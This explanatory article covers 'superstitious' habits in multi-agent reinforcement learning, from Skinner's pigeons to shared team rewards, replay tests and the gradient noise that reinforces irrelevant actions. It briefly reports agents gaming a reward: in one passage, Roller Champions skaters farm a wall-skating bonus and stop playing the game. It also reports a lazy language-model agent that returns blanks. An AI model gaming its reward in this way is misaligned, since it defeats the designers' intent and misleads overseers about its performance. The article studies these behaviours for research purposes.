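# Superstition in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how shared rewards teach irrelevant behaviour, and what larger batches and other remedies do about it

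## Background: accidental reinforcement and learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that good scores tended to follow. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once, often as a team that shares one score. A good score can follow an action that did nothing to produce it, and the program may take up the action anyway. Researchers call such a habit a superstition. This use of the word comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) reported that hungry birds developed odd rituals when food arrived on a timer.

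### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner kept each pigeon at 75 percent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual distinct enough that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counter-clockwise, making two or three turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

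Skinner explained the rituals by accidental reinforcement: food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when it arrived. The bird then did it more often, so the next delivery was more likely to coincide with the same movement and strengthen it again. The intervals between deliveries must be short, because over a long wait the bird's behaviour becomes more varied and many repetitions go unrewarded, which weakens the habit. Skinner found one minute much less effective than 15 seconds for starting a ritual. One bird that had learned to hop from its right foot to its left made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner switched off the clock that timed the food, before it almost stopped. The hop returned when the food resumed. After the hop was extinguished a second time, however, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage, which is roughly what one would expect if the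 first habit had arisen by coincidence.

The paper's evidence is thin. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that the paper omits details such as the number of subjects and sessions, and how close in time each movement came to the food. Only the hopping bird's behaviour was recorded mechanically.

### The challenge to his explanation

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much closer observation. They gave four of their six pigeons free food, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others, while an observer recorded sixteen kinds of behaviour. The behaviour settled into two classes. Soon after a feeding, when more food was not yet due, the birds turned, flapped or pecked at the floor, and these "interim" activities differed from bird to bird. Later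 in the interval, each bird began a "terminal" response that lasted until the food arrived. In all four birds, this response eventually became pecking, usually at the wall around the food opening.

Skinner's account has trouble explaining how the pecking arose. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, so food followed this act most often. Accidental reinforcement should have made this habit persist, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird never pecked in its first seven sessions and switched in the eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag saw a resemblance to Pavlov's conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal for food much as it responds to food itself. Here the signal was the passage of time, and pigeons respond to food by pecking. The two researchers conceded that this explanation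 was "not adequate as a universal account", partly because other laboratories had seen rituals other than pecking persist.

Later experiments provided evidence against both versions. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) gave four birds food every 15 seconds. The birds behaved almost identically, circling away from the hopper, coming back, then stepping, bobbing and bumping along the wall beside it. None took to pecking that wall. In a second experiment, they trained two birds to peck and two to turn before the free food began. This should have made it easier for accidental reinforcement to maintain those actions, but the birds did not later peck or turn more than usual. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, the birds mostly circled, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for seed. They concluded that regular feeding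 elicits parts of the species' normal food-seeking behaviour.

Skinner held to his view in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he was "quite sure" of the observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. But later work mostly counts against him. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) reviewed studies of pigeons, rats and people and found little support for accidental reinforcement as the cause of the rituals. In one of the human studies, only three of twenty students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

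There is some evidence on the other side. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, cite experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep pigeons pecking after the food stopped depending on the pecks, although pecking declines in most studies of such a switch. They also tested whether pigeons can tell if their peck caused an event, which six birds reported by choosing between two keys. The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going out and least accurate when it was food.

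Pigeons fed on a timer do fall into stereotyped movements, as Skinner observed. The accidental reinforcement he proposed can happen, but it probably does not account for most of what he saw. The main rival explanation, that food calls up foraging behaviour the bird already has, does not apply to a neural network that starts from random settings, because the network has no such behaviour. Its training rule also does more or less what Skinner supposed the food did.

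### Learning from reward

The agent is the program that chooses actions. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single match. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, though some versions give later rewards less weight.

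A policy gradient method makes sampled actions more likely when reward was better than expected and less likely when it was worse. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, sets out the basic form, which in one line is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)\,\bigl(G_t^i - b(s_t^i)\bigr)$$

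Here θ is the parameters, and π is the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in state *s*, at step *t* of episode *i*. The term with the triangle is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this action more probable in that state. *G* is the return that followed. The baseline, *b*, is subtracted from the return to reduce noise, and is normally an estimate of the return to expect from that state. Because it does not depend on which action the agent took, it leaves the average update unchanged. *G* minus *b* is the advantage, or how much better the return was than expected. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

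The learning rate, α, scales each update. The batch is the experience the algorithm averages into one update, here *m* episodes. Practitioners also count batches in time steps or in groups of episodes. The unit matters because a batch of 1,000 time steps holds only two episodes if each lasts 500.

Suppose an agent can jump or stand still, and the probability of a jump is a logistic function of a single parameter, starting at 50 percent. The agent jumps, and the return is one point above the baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1 and only this jump in the batch, the update raises the probability of a jump in the same state to about 51.2 percent. The calculation has no term for whether the jump produced the extra point. In this one update, as with Skinner's pigeon, the action becomes more likely because it came before the reward.

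The baseline adds a comparison that Skinner's account lacked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that closeness in time is not enough for a reward to sustain behaviour, because the reward must be more probable after the behaviour than at other times. The advantage makes a similar comparison, between what followed the action and what usually follows from that state. But it makes this comparison one sample at a time, and a single return can be higher than expected for reasons unconnected with the action. Brunskill describes the simplest estimate, which credits every action with the reward of the whole episode, as "unbiased but very noisy", meaning that it is correct on average but often far off in any one sample.

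The most common algorithm in work on game-playing teams is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that makes several passes over each batch instead of one. Moving an action's probability more than a set margin from its value when the agent acted brings no further gain in PPO's objective, which discourages large policy changes from any one batch.

### Several agents, one reward

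When several agents learn together, the designer must choose how to assign rewards. An individual reward is based on what each agent did itself, while a team reward is a reward or penalty given in full to every agent on the team, whoever caused it. A team reward can encourage agents to help each other. In a ball game, for example, an agent that passes to a better-placed teammate gains nothing from an individual reward for scoring, but receives the team reward if the teammate scores. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares both kinds of reward, along with two more elaborate signals, on simulated firefighting agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. In its shared-reward condition, every agent receives the team reward at every step.

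Competitive games add an opponent, and developers often supply one through self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier copies of their own policy. The opponent then improves along with the learner. Its actions can also bring the learner reward or punishment. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes a skating game in which a whole team is penalised whenever the other side earns a reward.

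Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions, by which agents, produced a reward. It arises even with a single agent, because a goal at step 400 may have depended on the shot or on an interception a hundred steps earlier. A team must also work out which agent's actions mattered. By step 400, three teammates have taken 1,200 actions between them, and the team receives a single reward for all of them.

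According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), the second difficulty arises because agents acting separately cannot determine their own contribution to a joint reward. They also have trouble telling a teammate's experiments from random events in the environment. One known consequence is the "lazy agent", which does little because the reward comes anyway. A superstitious agent has the opposite fault. It keeps doing something that does not help and, like the lazy agent, cannot tell what its own actions contribute.

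*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) measures that information as the mutual information between an agent's action and its reward signal, given the state, written I(A; Z | S). This is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reward when the state is already known. When it is near zero, the agent's actions have almost no correlation with the reward it learns from, and credit assignment becomes very hard. The measure is an average, but the paper notes that teams also change how the information is spread across states. An agent might have a large effect on the reward in a few states and hardly any in the rest.

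### What superstition means for a learning agent

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) applied Skinner's term to a trained network. The agent, playing a small game called Invest, kept running to a particular spot to wait for a payment that would have come anyway. In this sense, a superstition is a learned behaviour that persists because reward happened to follow it, though it does not cause the reward.

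This definition for learning agents is narrower than some usage in psychology. Timberlake and Lucas applied "superstitious" to any behaviour that emerges when food arrives regardless of what the animal does, "without presumption as to its causation". For learning agents, the behaviour must make no difference to the reward, and it must persist because it coincided with reward in the past. A useless habit left over from the network's random starting point would meet the first condition but not the second.

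Calling a policy superstitious also does not imply that it has beliefs. Research on people often treats superstitions mainly as beliefs; *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* calls them "first and foremost, beliefs", which a person may hold without acting on them. A policy maps states to probabilities of actions, and it can favour a useless action without representing what causes what. Skinner was careful on this point even with pigeons, writing that the bird "behaves as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food.

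## Two reported cases, and how to test for superstition

Two groups of researchers have used the word superstition about game-playing agents they trained. Bontrager and colleagues described a strange habit in detail, but their game has only one player. Iskander and colleagues trained teams on a shared reward and named superstition as a risk, but did not describe a habit.

### The agent that waited in the corner

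Invest is one of several games that Bontrager and colleagues call deceptive, because their rewards lead a learner away from the best policy. The agent starts with no points and picks up a few coins. It can then give points to any of three bankers by walking onto them. That banker takes the points, vanishes, and returns with a larger sum after a fixed number of game ticks. The game ends at a time limit.

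| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay (ticks) | Profit per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.067 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.133 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.056 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. An agent that uses only one should pick Red, which earns twice as much per tick as Green. The game is hard because every investment looks like a loss at first. With the Green banker, the agent loses 3 points immediately and takes about thirty other actions before it gets 5 back.

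The researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method in which the network also learns to estimate the expected return and uses that estimate as the baseline. They trained five agents from different random starting points, using only the screen's pixels as input, for five million frames each. Twelve copies of the game ran in parallel and each contributed five steps to an update, so the batch was only 60 time steps.

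All five agents learned the same routine. They collected the coins, invested with the Green banker, then ran to a corner on the far right of the board and waited. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. When the banker reappeared, they ran back, invested again and returned to their corner. They lost points by walking away, because they could have reinvested sooner if they had stood next to the banker. When the researchers repeated the training, they saw the same behaviour with a different waiting spot.

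The trained agents averaged 69.6 points. Return42, the best of six planning programs, averaged 190.12, though planning programs have the advantage of being able to simulate the game ahead before each move. The other five scored below 18, so the agent with the odd habit came second of seven. It probably trailed Return42 mostly because it ignored Red and Blue, since investing with all three bankers earns up to 3.8 times as much per tick as investing with Green alone.

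Bontrager and colleagues explain the walk in two ways. In their discussion, they assume that the agent wandered off after investing, happened to be standing in the corner when the payment came, and kept going back. Skinner explained his pigeons' behaviour the same way. In their results, however, they point out that the time the agent took to reach the corner correlated with the arrival of the payment, so the agent may have used the walk to keep track of time.

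The agent can see the banker return, but it probably still needs a clock because of how A2C learns. Each update used five steps of actual reward and the network's own estimate of the reward after that. For credit to travel back from the payment to the investment, the estimate has to rise as the payment gets closer, so something on the screen must show how much time has passed. Successive frames look the same if the agent stands still beside an empty square, but if it walks away, its position shows roughly how long ago it invested. This reasoning applies to a network that sees only the last few frames and has no other memory. That is the default in the software the researchers used, but they do not specify which version they ran.

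*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that used movement as a clock. The agents learned to watch two flashes up to 1.7 seconds apart, then wait equally long before looking at a target. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did this almost perfectly and kept their gaze nearly still between the flashes. Agents without this memory learned more slowly and were less accurate. After the first flash, they moved their gaze along a fixed path, so its position at the second flash indicated how much time had passed. Someone who did not know the task could easily have mistaken these movements for a ritual.

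The training history of Invest is also consistent with the clock explanation. Untrained agents scored fairly well because they bumped into all three bankers by accident. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss, giving up Blue first, then Red, then Green, and their scores fell. They went back to investing regularly with Green once they could predict its payment. All five also ended up on the same side of the board, whereas accidents should have scattered them more widely. However, any agent that keeps pushing in one direction will also end up in a corner.

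There is also some evidence that the walk was an accident. The agents waited after they reached the corner, so the walk alone cannot have timed the whole delay. The spot changed after retraining, which suggests a coincidence, although it would also fit a clock if the two spots were about equally far from the banker. Both explanations could be true if chance decided which of several possible clocks an agent adopted. On balance the clock seems more likely, so Invest is a doubtful example of superstition. The walk did not cause the payment, but it may have helped the agent learn to invest at all.

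### Roller Champions

In Ubisoft's Roller Champions, two teams of three skate around an oval arena. When a team carries the ball through a series of checkpoints in order, the goal opens for that team alone, and the team can score by throwing the ball in. Iskander and colleagues gave a reward of 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint and 2 for each point scored. Every member of the team received the full reward, and the other team received a penalty scaled by an adjustable multiplier.

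They trained the agents with PPO and self-play, in episodes that ended after one goal. An episode lasted about 30 seconds at first and about 15 once the agents had learned to score. A new model took one to four days to train.

When a player scores a one-point goal in this system, both teammates also get a reward of 2, even if one of them was jumping on the spot at the other end of the arena. The three opponents may all be punished for a goal that only one of them could have stopped. Iskander and colleagues conclude that agents rewarded and punished for other players' actions "are susceptible to superstition". They then give their remedy: "Batch size is increased to prevent superstition." They don't elaborate on how the larger batch helped.

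The researchers give almost none of the information needed to judge the remedy. They do not state the batch size before or after the increase, report a run with a smaller batch for comparison, or describe a superstitious behaviour that went away. They may have seen a problem and fixed it, or they may have raised the batch size as a precaution. The omission is understandable, since the paper was written to show that a game studio can train usable agents quickly, but it means that what they say about batch size is a practitioner's remark with no measurement to support it.

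The Invest study cites Bontrager and colleagues on superstition, but their agent had no teammates and they did not compare batch sizes. The Invest study can support the claim that a network may pick up a strange habit, but it provides no evidence about whether shared rewards make such habits more common or larger batches make them rarer.

Iskander and colleagues describe some odd behaviour, most of which turned out to have a use. In earlier models, for example, teammates skated in a bunch for the whole match. The researchers suspected the cause was a rule that gave players extra speed in another skater's wake. After the designers weakened the rule, agents in later models rarely skated together. The superstition claim would have been much stronger if the researchers had similarly documented a habit that had no benefit and vanished with a larger batch. The only candidate is a tendency to clump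 together in one spot at 12 million training steps, which had faded by 20 million. The researchers do not explain it, and it could just be what half-trained agents do.

### Replacing the suspect action

Watching an agent isn't enough to tell whether its habit is superstitious. But unlike someone studying a pigeon, a researcher can copy a trained network, freeze it and run it again from the same moment.

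Suppose that a defender in a ball game keeps jumping while the ball is at the far end. The researcher saves the state of the match just before the jumping starts and runs two copies from there, with the same random numbers. In one copy the defender jumps as usual. In the other, each time the policy picks a jump in this situation, the software substitutes a different action. (Replacing a single jump would barely register, because the agent would jump again a moment later.) All the policies stay frozen, but the other players remain free to react to what they see. After *n* such pairs, taken from separate matches, the estimated effect of the habit is:

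$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^{\text{keep}} - R_i^{\text{swap}}\right), \qquad \text{with a 95 percent interval of about } \hat{\Delta} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*R* is the team's return and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the paired returns. A useful habit gives a positive result. A superstition should give a result close to zero, or below zero if the habit wastes time, as the walk in Invest did.

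To claim that an effect is close to zero, the researcher must first decide what size of effect is too small to matter, then collect enough pairs to measure an effect of that size. If *s* is 2, the value of a one-point goal in Roller Champions, 1,600 pairs give an interval of about ±0.1. At 15 seconds an episode, that takes about 13 hours of play. Iskander and colleagues ran up to 15 copies of the game at once, so they could have finished in less than an hour, compared with days of training.

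Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, build the same comparison into the training of language-model teams. They freeze the conversation at a given point, swap one agent's message for an alternative, replay the rest and compare the team's returns.

If a habit appears only in response to a particular cue, it makes sense to test for it by changing the cue instead of the action. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual, where searching helps, and half were mathematical. In one experiment they put a meaningless tag, made to look like a web index number, on every factual question. They then gave the trained agent school maths problems both with and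 without the tag. It searched the web in 40.1 percent of cases with the tag and 0.9 percent without. For an agent trained without tags, the figures were 1.5 and 0.1 percent.

The agent solved 83.0 percent of the tagged problems and 84.4 percent of the untagged ones, so its scores revealed almost nothing about what it was doing. The reward depended only on the final answer, so pointless searches were not penalised. This behaviour is closely related to superstition but not quite the same, because searching had earned the agent real rewards on the factual questions, and the agent then carried it over to problems where it was useless. The paired design would work equally well for a team, for instance to check whether a defender's jumps depend on a teammate having the ball.

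### Showing that reward created the habit

Even if the replacement test shows that a habit is useless, something other than reward may have produced it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They trained pairs of agents on simple one-round games in which each agent could send the other a symbol before acting. The payoffs changed at random every round, so knowing what the other agent was about to do would have helped.

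After training, an agent's symbol carried information about its next action, as it would in real communication, but the other agent hardly ever responded when the researchers changed the symbol. Changing it had a negligible effect in 89.3 percent of games with two actions per player and in 99.9 percent of games with eight. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced their messages with random ones before delivery, so that an agent's choice of symbol could not affect the outcome. The link between symbols and actions was about as strong as before, with mutual information of 0.198 against 0.202 in the two-action games.

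This habit was a by-product of network layers shared between symbols and actions, although it resembled a superstition in being regular and achieving nothing. Lowe and colleagues tested this by leaving the part of the network that produced the symbols untrained. Reward could not shape that part, yet the link between symbols and actions still appeared, at 0.171. When they gave symbols and actions entirely separate networks, it dropped to 0.028. To choose an action, the network sorts situations by the action they call for, and even a randomly set output for symbols will partly follow this sorting.

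A test for superstition needs a control. For the jumping defender, the researcher could train a second set of agents on individual rewards and keep everything else the same. If the jumping disappears, the teammates' rewards were probably sustaining it. If it remains, it has some other source.

Both versions need several training runs from different random seeds. A useful action should turn up in most runs, whereas an accidental one should vary, so that one defender jumps, another spins and a third does nothing unusual. Extra runs matter more than extra test episodes, because a thousand episodes with one trained network show only what that network does. Five runs, as in the Invest study, are few. If two of five produce a superstition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent.

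The choice of substitute also matters. Lowe and colleagues warn against removing an agent's messages at test time, because networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on and may fail even if the messages held no useful information. Teammates could fail for the same reason if they suddenly see a defender frozen in place. It is safer to substitute something the defender often does in ordinary play, and to try more than one substitute.

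### An audit of credit signals

Replaying a game thousands of times is slow, so researchers who train language-model agents have looked for quicker ways to tell which steps mattered. One is to ask another language model to judge each step. Another, called implicit credit, calculates a score from the probabilities that a model assigns to the action. If such scores were reliable, researchers could use them to identify superstitious actions without replay. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) checked them against replay in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which a single agent either succeeds or fails.

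The audit covered 172 fixed turns from recorded runs. From each turn, Zhang ran the task to the end many times, with the original action and with alternatives, for 27,520 continuations in total. These were divided into two banks with different random seeds, so that one could be used to check the other.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, concluded that the scores did no better than chance at finding the steps that changed the outcome. The October revision instead reports a modest positive relation between the judge's scores and the replay results, and leaves the question open for implicit credit. In one test on 30 failed runs, Zhang used the agent's confidence or the implicit score to choose a turn, and replay results to choose a better action for it. This raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over rerunning the original action. Choosing the turn at random produced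 most of the same gain, coming within 3.33 points, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

Replay also gave imprecise estimates. With 16 continuations per action in each bank, the two banks' estimates correlated fairly well on the size of the effects (0.736) but poorly on the ranking of the turns (0.330). Sampling noise could account for much of this. If about 42 percent of runs succeed, as they did for Zhang's untrained agent, the difference in success rate between two sets of 16 runs has a 95 percent interval of roughly ±34 percentage points. A few large effects would stand out from that noise, but the small ones would be ranked almost at random. Replaying a suspected superstition once, or even a dozen times, therefore shows very little.

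Zhang's original analysis also suggested that implicit credit mostly measured how probable the agent already considered the action. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.752 across 47 runs. After adjusting for that probability, the score's correlation with the replayed effect was −0.004. In one run the agent tried four times in a row to take a cloth from a toilet. The first attempt did nothing, yet the scorer's confidence in the repeats was above 0.9999. Such a score is poorly suited to finding superstitions, because training has made those actions more probable and the score would therefore tend to be high for them.

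Low confidence was no better at identifying the important turns. Zhang flagged the 13.1 percent of turns on which the agent was least confident, and these included 11.9 percent of the turns that had mattered, about what a random selection would catch.

In the same audit, Zhang trained agents on seven different credit signals and decided beforehand to treat differences within 3 percentage points as equivalent. With 128 test tasks, though, the experiment could only detect differences of about 11.8 points or more, so Zhang reported the comparisons as inconclusive instead of claiming that the signals were equally good. When a replacement test finds "no effect" from a defender's jumps, it is likewise important to check how small an effect the test could have detected.

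### Habits that resemble superstition

Agents sometimes exploit a reward in a way that looks like superstition. Iskander and colleagues wanted their skaters to use the walls of the arena, so they tried giving the ball carrier a reward of up to 0.003 for skating there, with more for greater height. The agents learned to collect this reward and stopped playing the game. It would take 667 of these rewards at the top rate to match a one-point goal, but the agents could collect them without passing any checkpoints. This was not superstition, because the skating caused the reward. The replacement test would show this only if *R* is the reward used in training. If *R* counted goals instead, the skating would look useless or harmful. Without the extra reward, the agents still learned to skate on the walls, to avoid opponents.

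Conventions between teammates are harder to judge. If a defender's jump has come to signal "pass to me", replacing it will hurt the team, even though the jump is arbitrary and another team might use a spin. The test correctly counts the jump as useful, as long as the teammates can react to its absence. If the researcher replayed the teammates' recorded actions instead, the jump would appear to do nothing.

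Some conventions are useful mainly during learning. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes groups of agents with taboos. Breaking a taboo marks an agent, and others earn a reward for punishing marked agents. Adding an arbitrary taboo to the rules helped the agents learn faster and more stably, apparently because it gave them more practice at enforcement. Each agent has a good reason to obey the taboo, since it may be punished otherwise. But a test on finished policies would not show the benefit to the group's learning, which can only be measured by training groups with and without the rule.

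Lazy agents can produce the same test result as superstitious ones, since replacing the actions of either may leave the return unchanged. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that laziness, like superstition, may come from confusion about which agent caused the team's reward. The researcher can tell the two apart by counting how often the agent performs each action before and after training. A superstitious agent should perform some particular action much more often after training.

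Idleness can also have a cause unrelated to confused credit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of language-model agents, one to plan and one to reason. To measure influence, they blocked the model's attention to one agent's step and recorded how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell sharply during training, and the agent often returned blanks or copied the planner. The pair's score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The researchers traced part of the problem to a term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns. This term gives more weight to short exchanges, and lazy replies tend to make exchanges shorter, so the update favoured idleness systematically rather than by coincidence.

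Some actions help an agent keep time, as the walk in Invest may have done. The replacement test alone would be hard to interpret for such actions. If the researcher held the agent next to the Green banker, the payment would still arrive, but the agent's score could drop because its network may never have learned what to do from that square.

Retraining under changed conditions would be more informative. If the agent used the walk as a clock, adding a countdown to the screen or memory to the network should make the walk unnecessary. If the walk was an accident, similar habits should still appear in some runs. Lengthening the Green banker's delay should make agents that time themselves this way take longer walks. Bontrager and colleagues guessed that a larger board might have let the agent learn to use the other bankers, because it could then have found a spot that matched their longer delays,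 but they did not report trying one.

A newer benchmark, *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that memory matters. Its agents cooked soup in an oven that didn't show when the soup was ready. Networks with enough memory learned the timing tasks, while the network without memory showed only limited ability.

The oven task can also make useful behaviour look like superstition. An agent can keep trying the oven until the soup comes out, which carries no penalty and requires no sense of time. Nearly all of these attempts fail, and removing any one of the early ones would not change the reward. But if the researcher removed every attempt, the agent would never get the soup.

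## How a shared reward reinforces an action that did nothing

Tests on a finished policy can show that a habit is useless, but they don't explain how training produced it. For that we need the update rule. When a team shares one reward, every agent computes its update from the same advantage. For agent *i* and a single step, the update is:

$$g_i = A_{\text{team}}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s), \qquad A_{\text{team}} = R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) - b(s)$$

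Here *R* is the return of the whole team, *b* is the baseline, and θᵢ denotes agent *i*'s parameters. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the multi-agent version of PPO in this form, with the same team advantage in every agent's term. The advantage depends on every agent's action, while the factor it multiplies depends only on agent *i*'s.

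### Zero on average, but rarely zero in practice

Suppose agent *i*'s action has no effect on the return, and the agents choose independently once they have seen the state. The two factors are then statistically independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \mathbb{E}[A_{\text{team}}]\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[A_{\text{team}}]\;\nabla\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) = 0$$

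The last sum is a sum of probabilities, so it is always 1 and its gradient is zero. This is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, even if the baseline is badly wrong.

The average squared update, however, is the average squared advantage multiplied by the average squared length of the log-probability gradient. This product is zero only if the advantage is always zero or the policy is already deterministic. The correct update for an irrelevant action is zero, but nearly every finite sample gives a nonzero one.

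A one-step game with five agents illustrates this. Agent *i* either hops or stands still, and neither action has any effect. Each of the other four agents adds +1 or −1 to the team's return, at random and with equal probability. Agent *i*'s policy has one parameter, the logit θ, and it hops with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for hopping and −*p* for standing still, so it starts at +0.5 or −0.5. The average return and the baseline are both zero.

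| Teammates' total | Probability | Update to the hop logit if the agent hops | If it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 1/16 | +2 | −2 |
| +2 | 1/4 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1/4 | −1 | +1 |
| −4 | 1/16 | −2 | +2 |

When the teammates do well, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing, and when they do badly, less likely. The updates average zero, and their variance is 0.25 × 4 = 1, where 4 is the variance of the teammates' total. Averaging over a batch of 16 episodes reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, but about 90 percent of these batches still move the logit. With a learning rate of 0.1, a typical batch changes the probability of hopping by about 0.6 percentage points.

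Now let each hop cost the team 0.05. The true gradient becomes −0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0125, so on average training discourages hopping. But the noise in a batch of 16 episodes is twenty times larger, and a normal approximation gives a 48 percent chance that an update makes hopping more likely. (The exact figure for this game is 45 percent, because in one batch out of ten the teammates' contributions cancel completely and only the cost is left.)

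Over many updates the errors partly cancel. While *p* is near one half, the effect of the penalty for hopping grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random error grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 updates there is a 31 percent chance that the agent hops more than it did at the start. After 400 updates, or 6,400 episodes, the chance is 16 percent.

Real episodes have many steps, so a single reward can reinforce many irrelevant actions at once. In Roller Champions, the skating game in which Iskander and colleagues suspected superstition, an agent chose an action every 15 physics updates. At the engine's default rate, that is every 0.3 seconds, or about 50 choices in a 15-second episode. A goal could therefore make up to 50 choices by each of three teammates more likely, though discounting would give the early ones less weight.

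### Why a habit can stick

For an irrelevant action to become a habit, its probability has to wander a long way from where it started and then stay there. In the hopping game without a cost, the logit takes a random walk. The variance of one step, for a batch of 16 episodes and learning rate α, is:

$$\text{Var}(\Delta\theta) = \alpha^2\,\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{16}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the agent hops half the time, 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent, so the walk slows as the policy approaches certainty. At 99 percent, a typical step in the logit is a fifth of its size at 50 percent. The step in the probability is more than a hundred times smaller, because the same change in the logit moves *p* much less near certainty.

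If the walk is treated as continuous, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 9,600 updates on average to reach a hopping probability of either 90 or 10 percent, and about 94,500 to reach 99 or 1 percent. The walk never stops permanently, because the average step is zero and there is always some noise. But from 99 percent, the probability is equally likely to reach 99.99 percent first or return to 50 percent first.

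The slowdown is weaker with Adam, an optimiser common in deep reinforcement learning, because Adam divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Unlike the one-parameter game, a neural network shares parameters between situations, so learning something useful in one situation can strengthen or undo a habit in another.

An agent with a near-certain policy also gets almost no evidence about the alternative. If it hops 99.9 percent of the time, 98 percent of batches of 16 episodes contain no instance of standing still to compare with hopping. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a severe case in a bidding agent that earns nothing unless it bids above a threshold. A noisy update can push most of its bids below the threshold. The agent then rarely makes the winning bid it needs to recover, and a batch without one has a gradient of zero.

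Teammates can also stop a habit from changing. Suppose the other four agents learn to contribute +1 every time. The return is then always 4, the baseline soon becomes 4, and the advantage is zero. With the noise gone, the hop logit stops changing, perhaps leaving the probability of hopping at 80 percent. If hopping slightly reduced the reward, training could remove the habit, because the reduction would be easy to detect once the teammates were predictable. This suggests that the habits most likely to survive a long training run are those that barely reduce the reward.

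The game also gives a rough idea of how cheap a habit must be. If each hop costs *c*, the same continuous approximation gives the chance that the agent reaches 90 percent hopping before it reaches 10 percent:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1 + 9^{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{8c}{\alpha} \quad \text{for a batch of 16 episodes}$$

With no penalty for the action, this probability is 50 percent. At a learning rate of 0.1, it is 29 percent with a penalty of 0.005 but only about 1 in 6,600 with a penalty of 0.05. The 48 percent figure, taken alone, therefore exaggerates the danger, because it describes individual updates, which are much closer to coin flips than the sum of thousands of them. A higher learning rate makes luck more important, and raising it tenfold has the same effect on this probability as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

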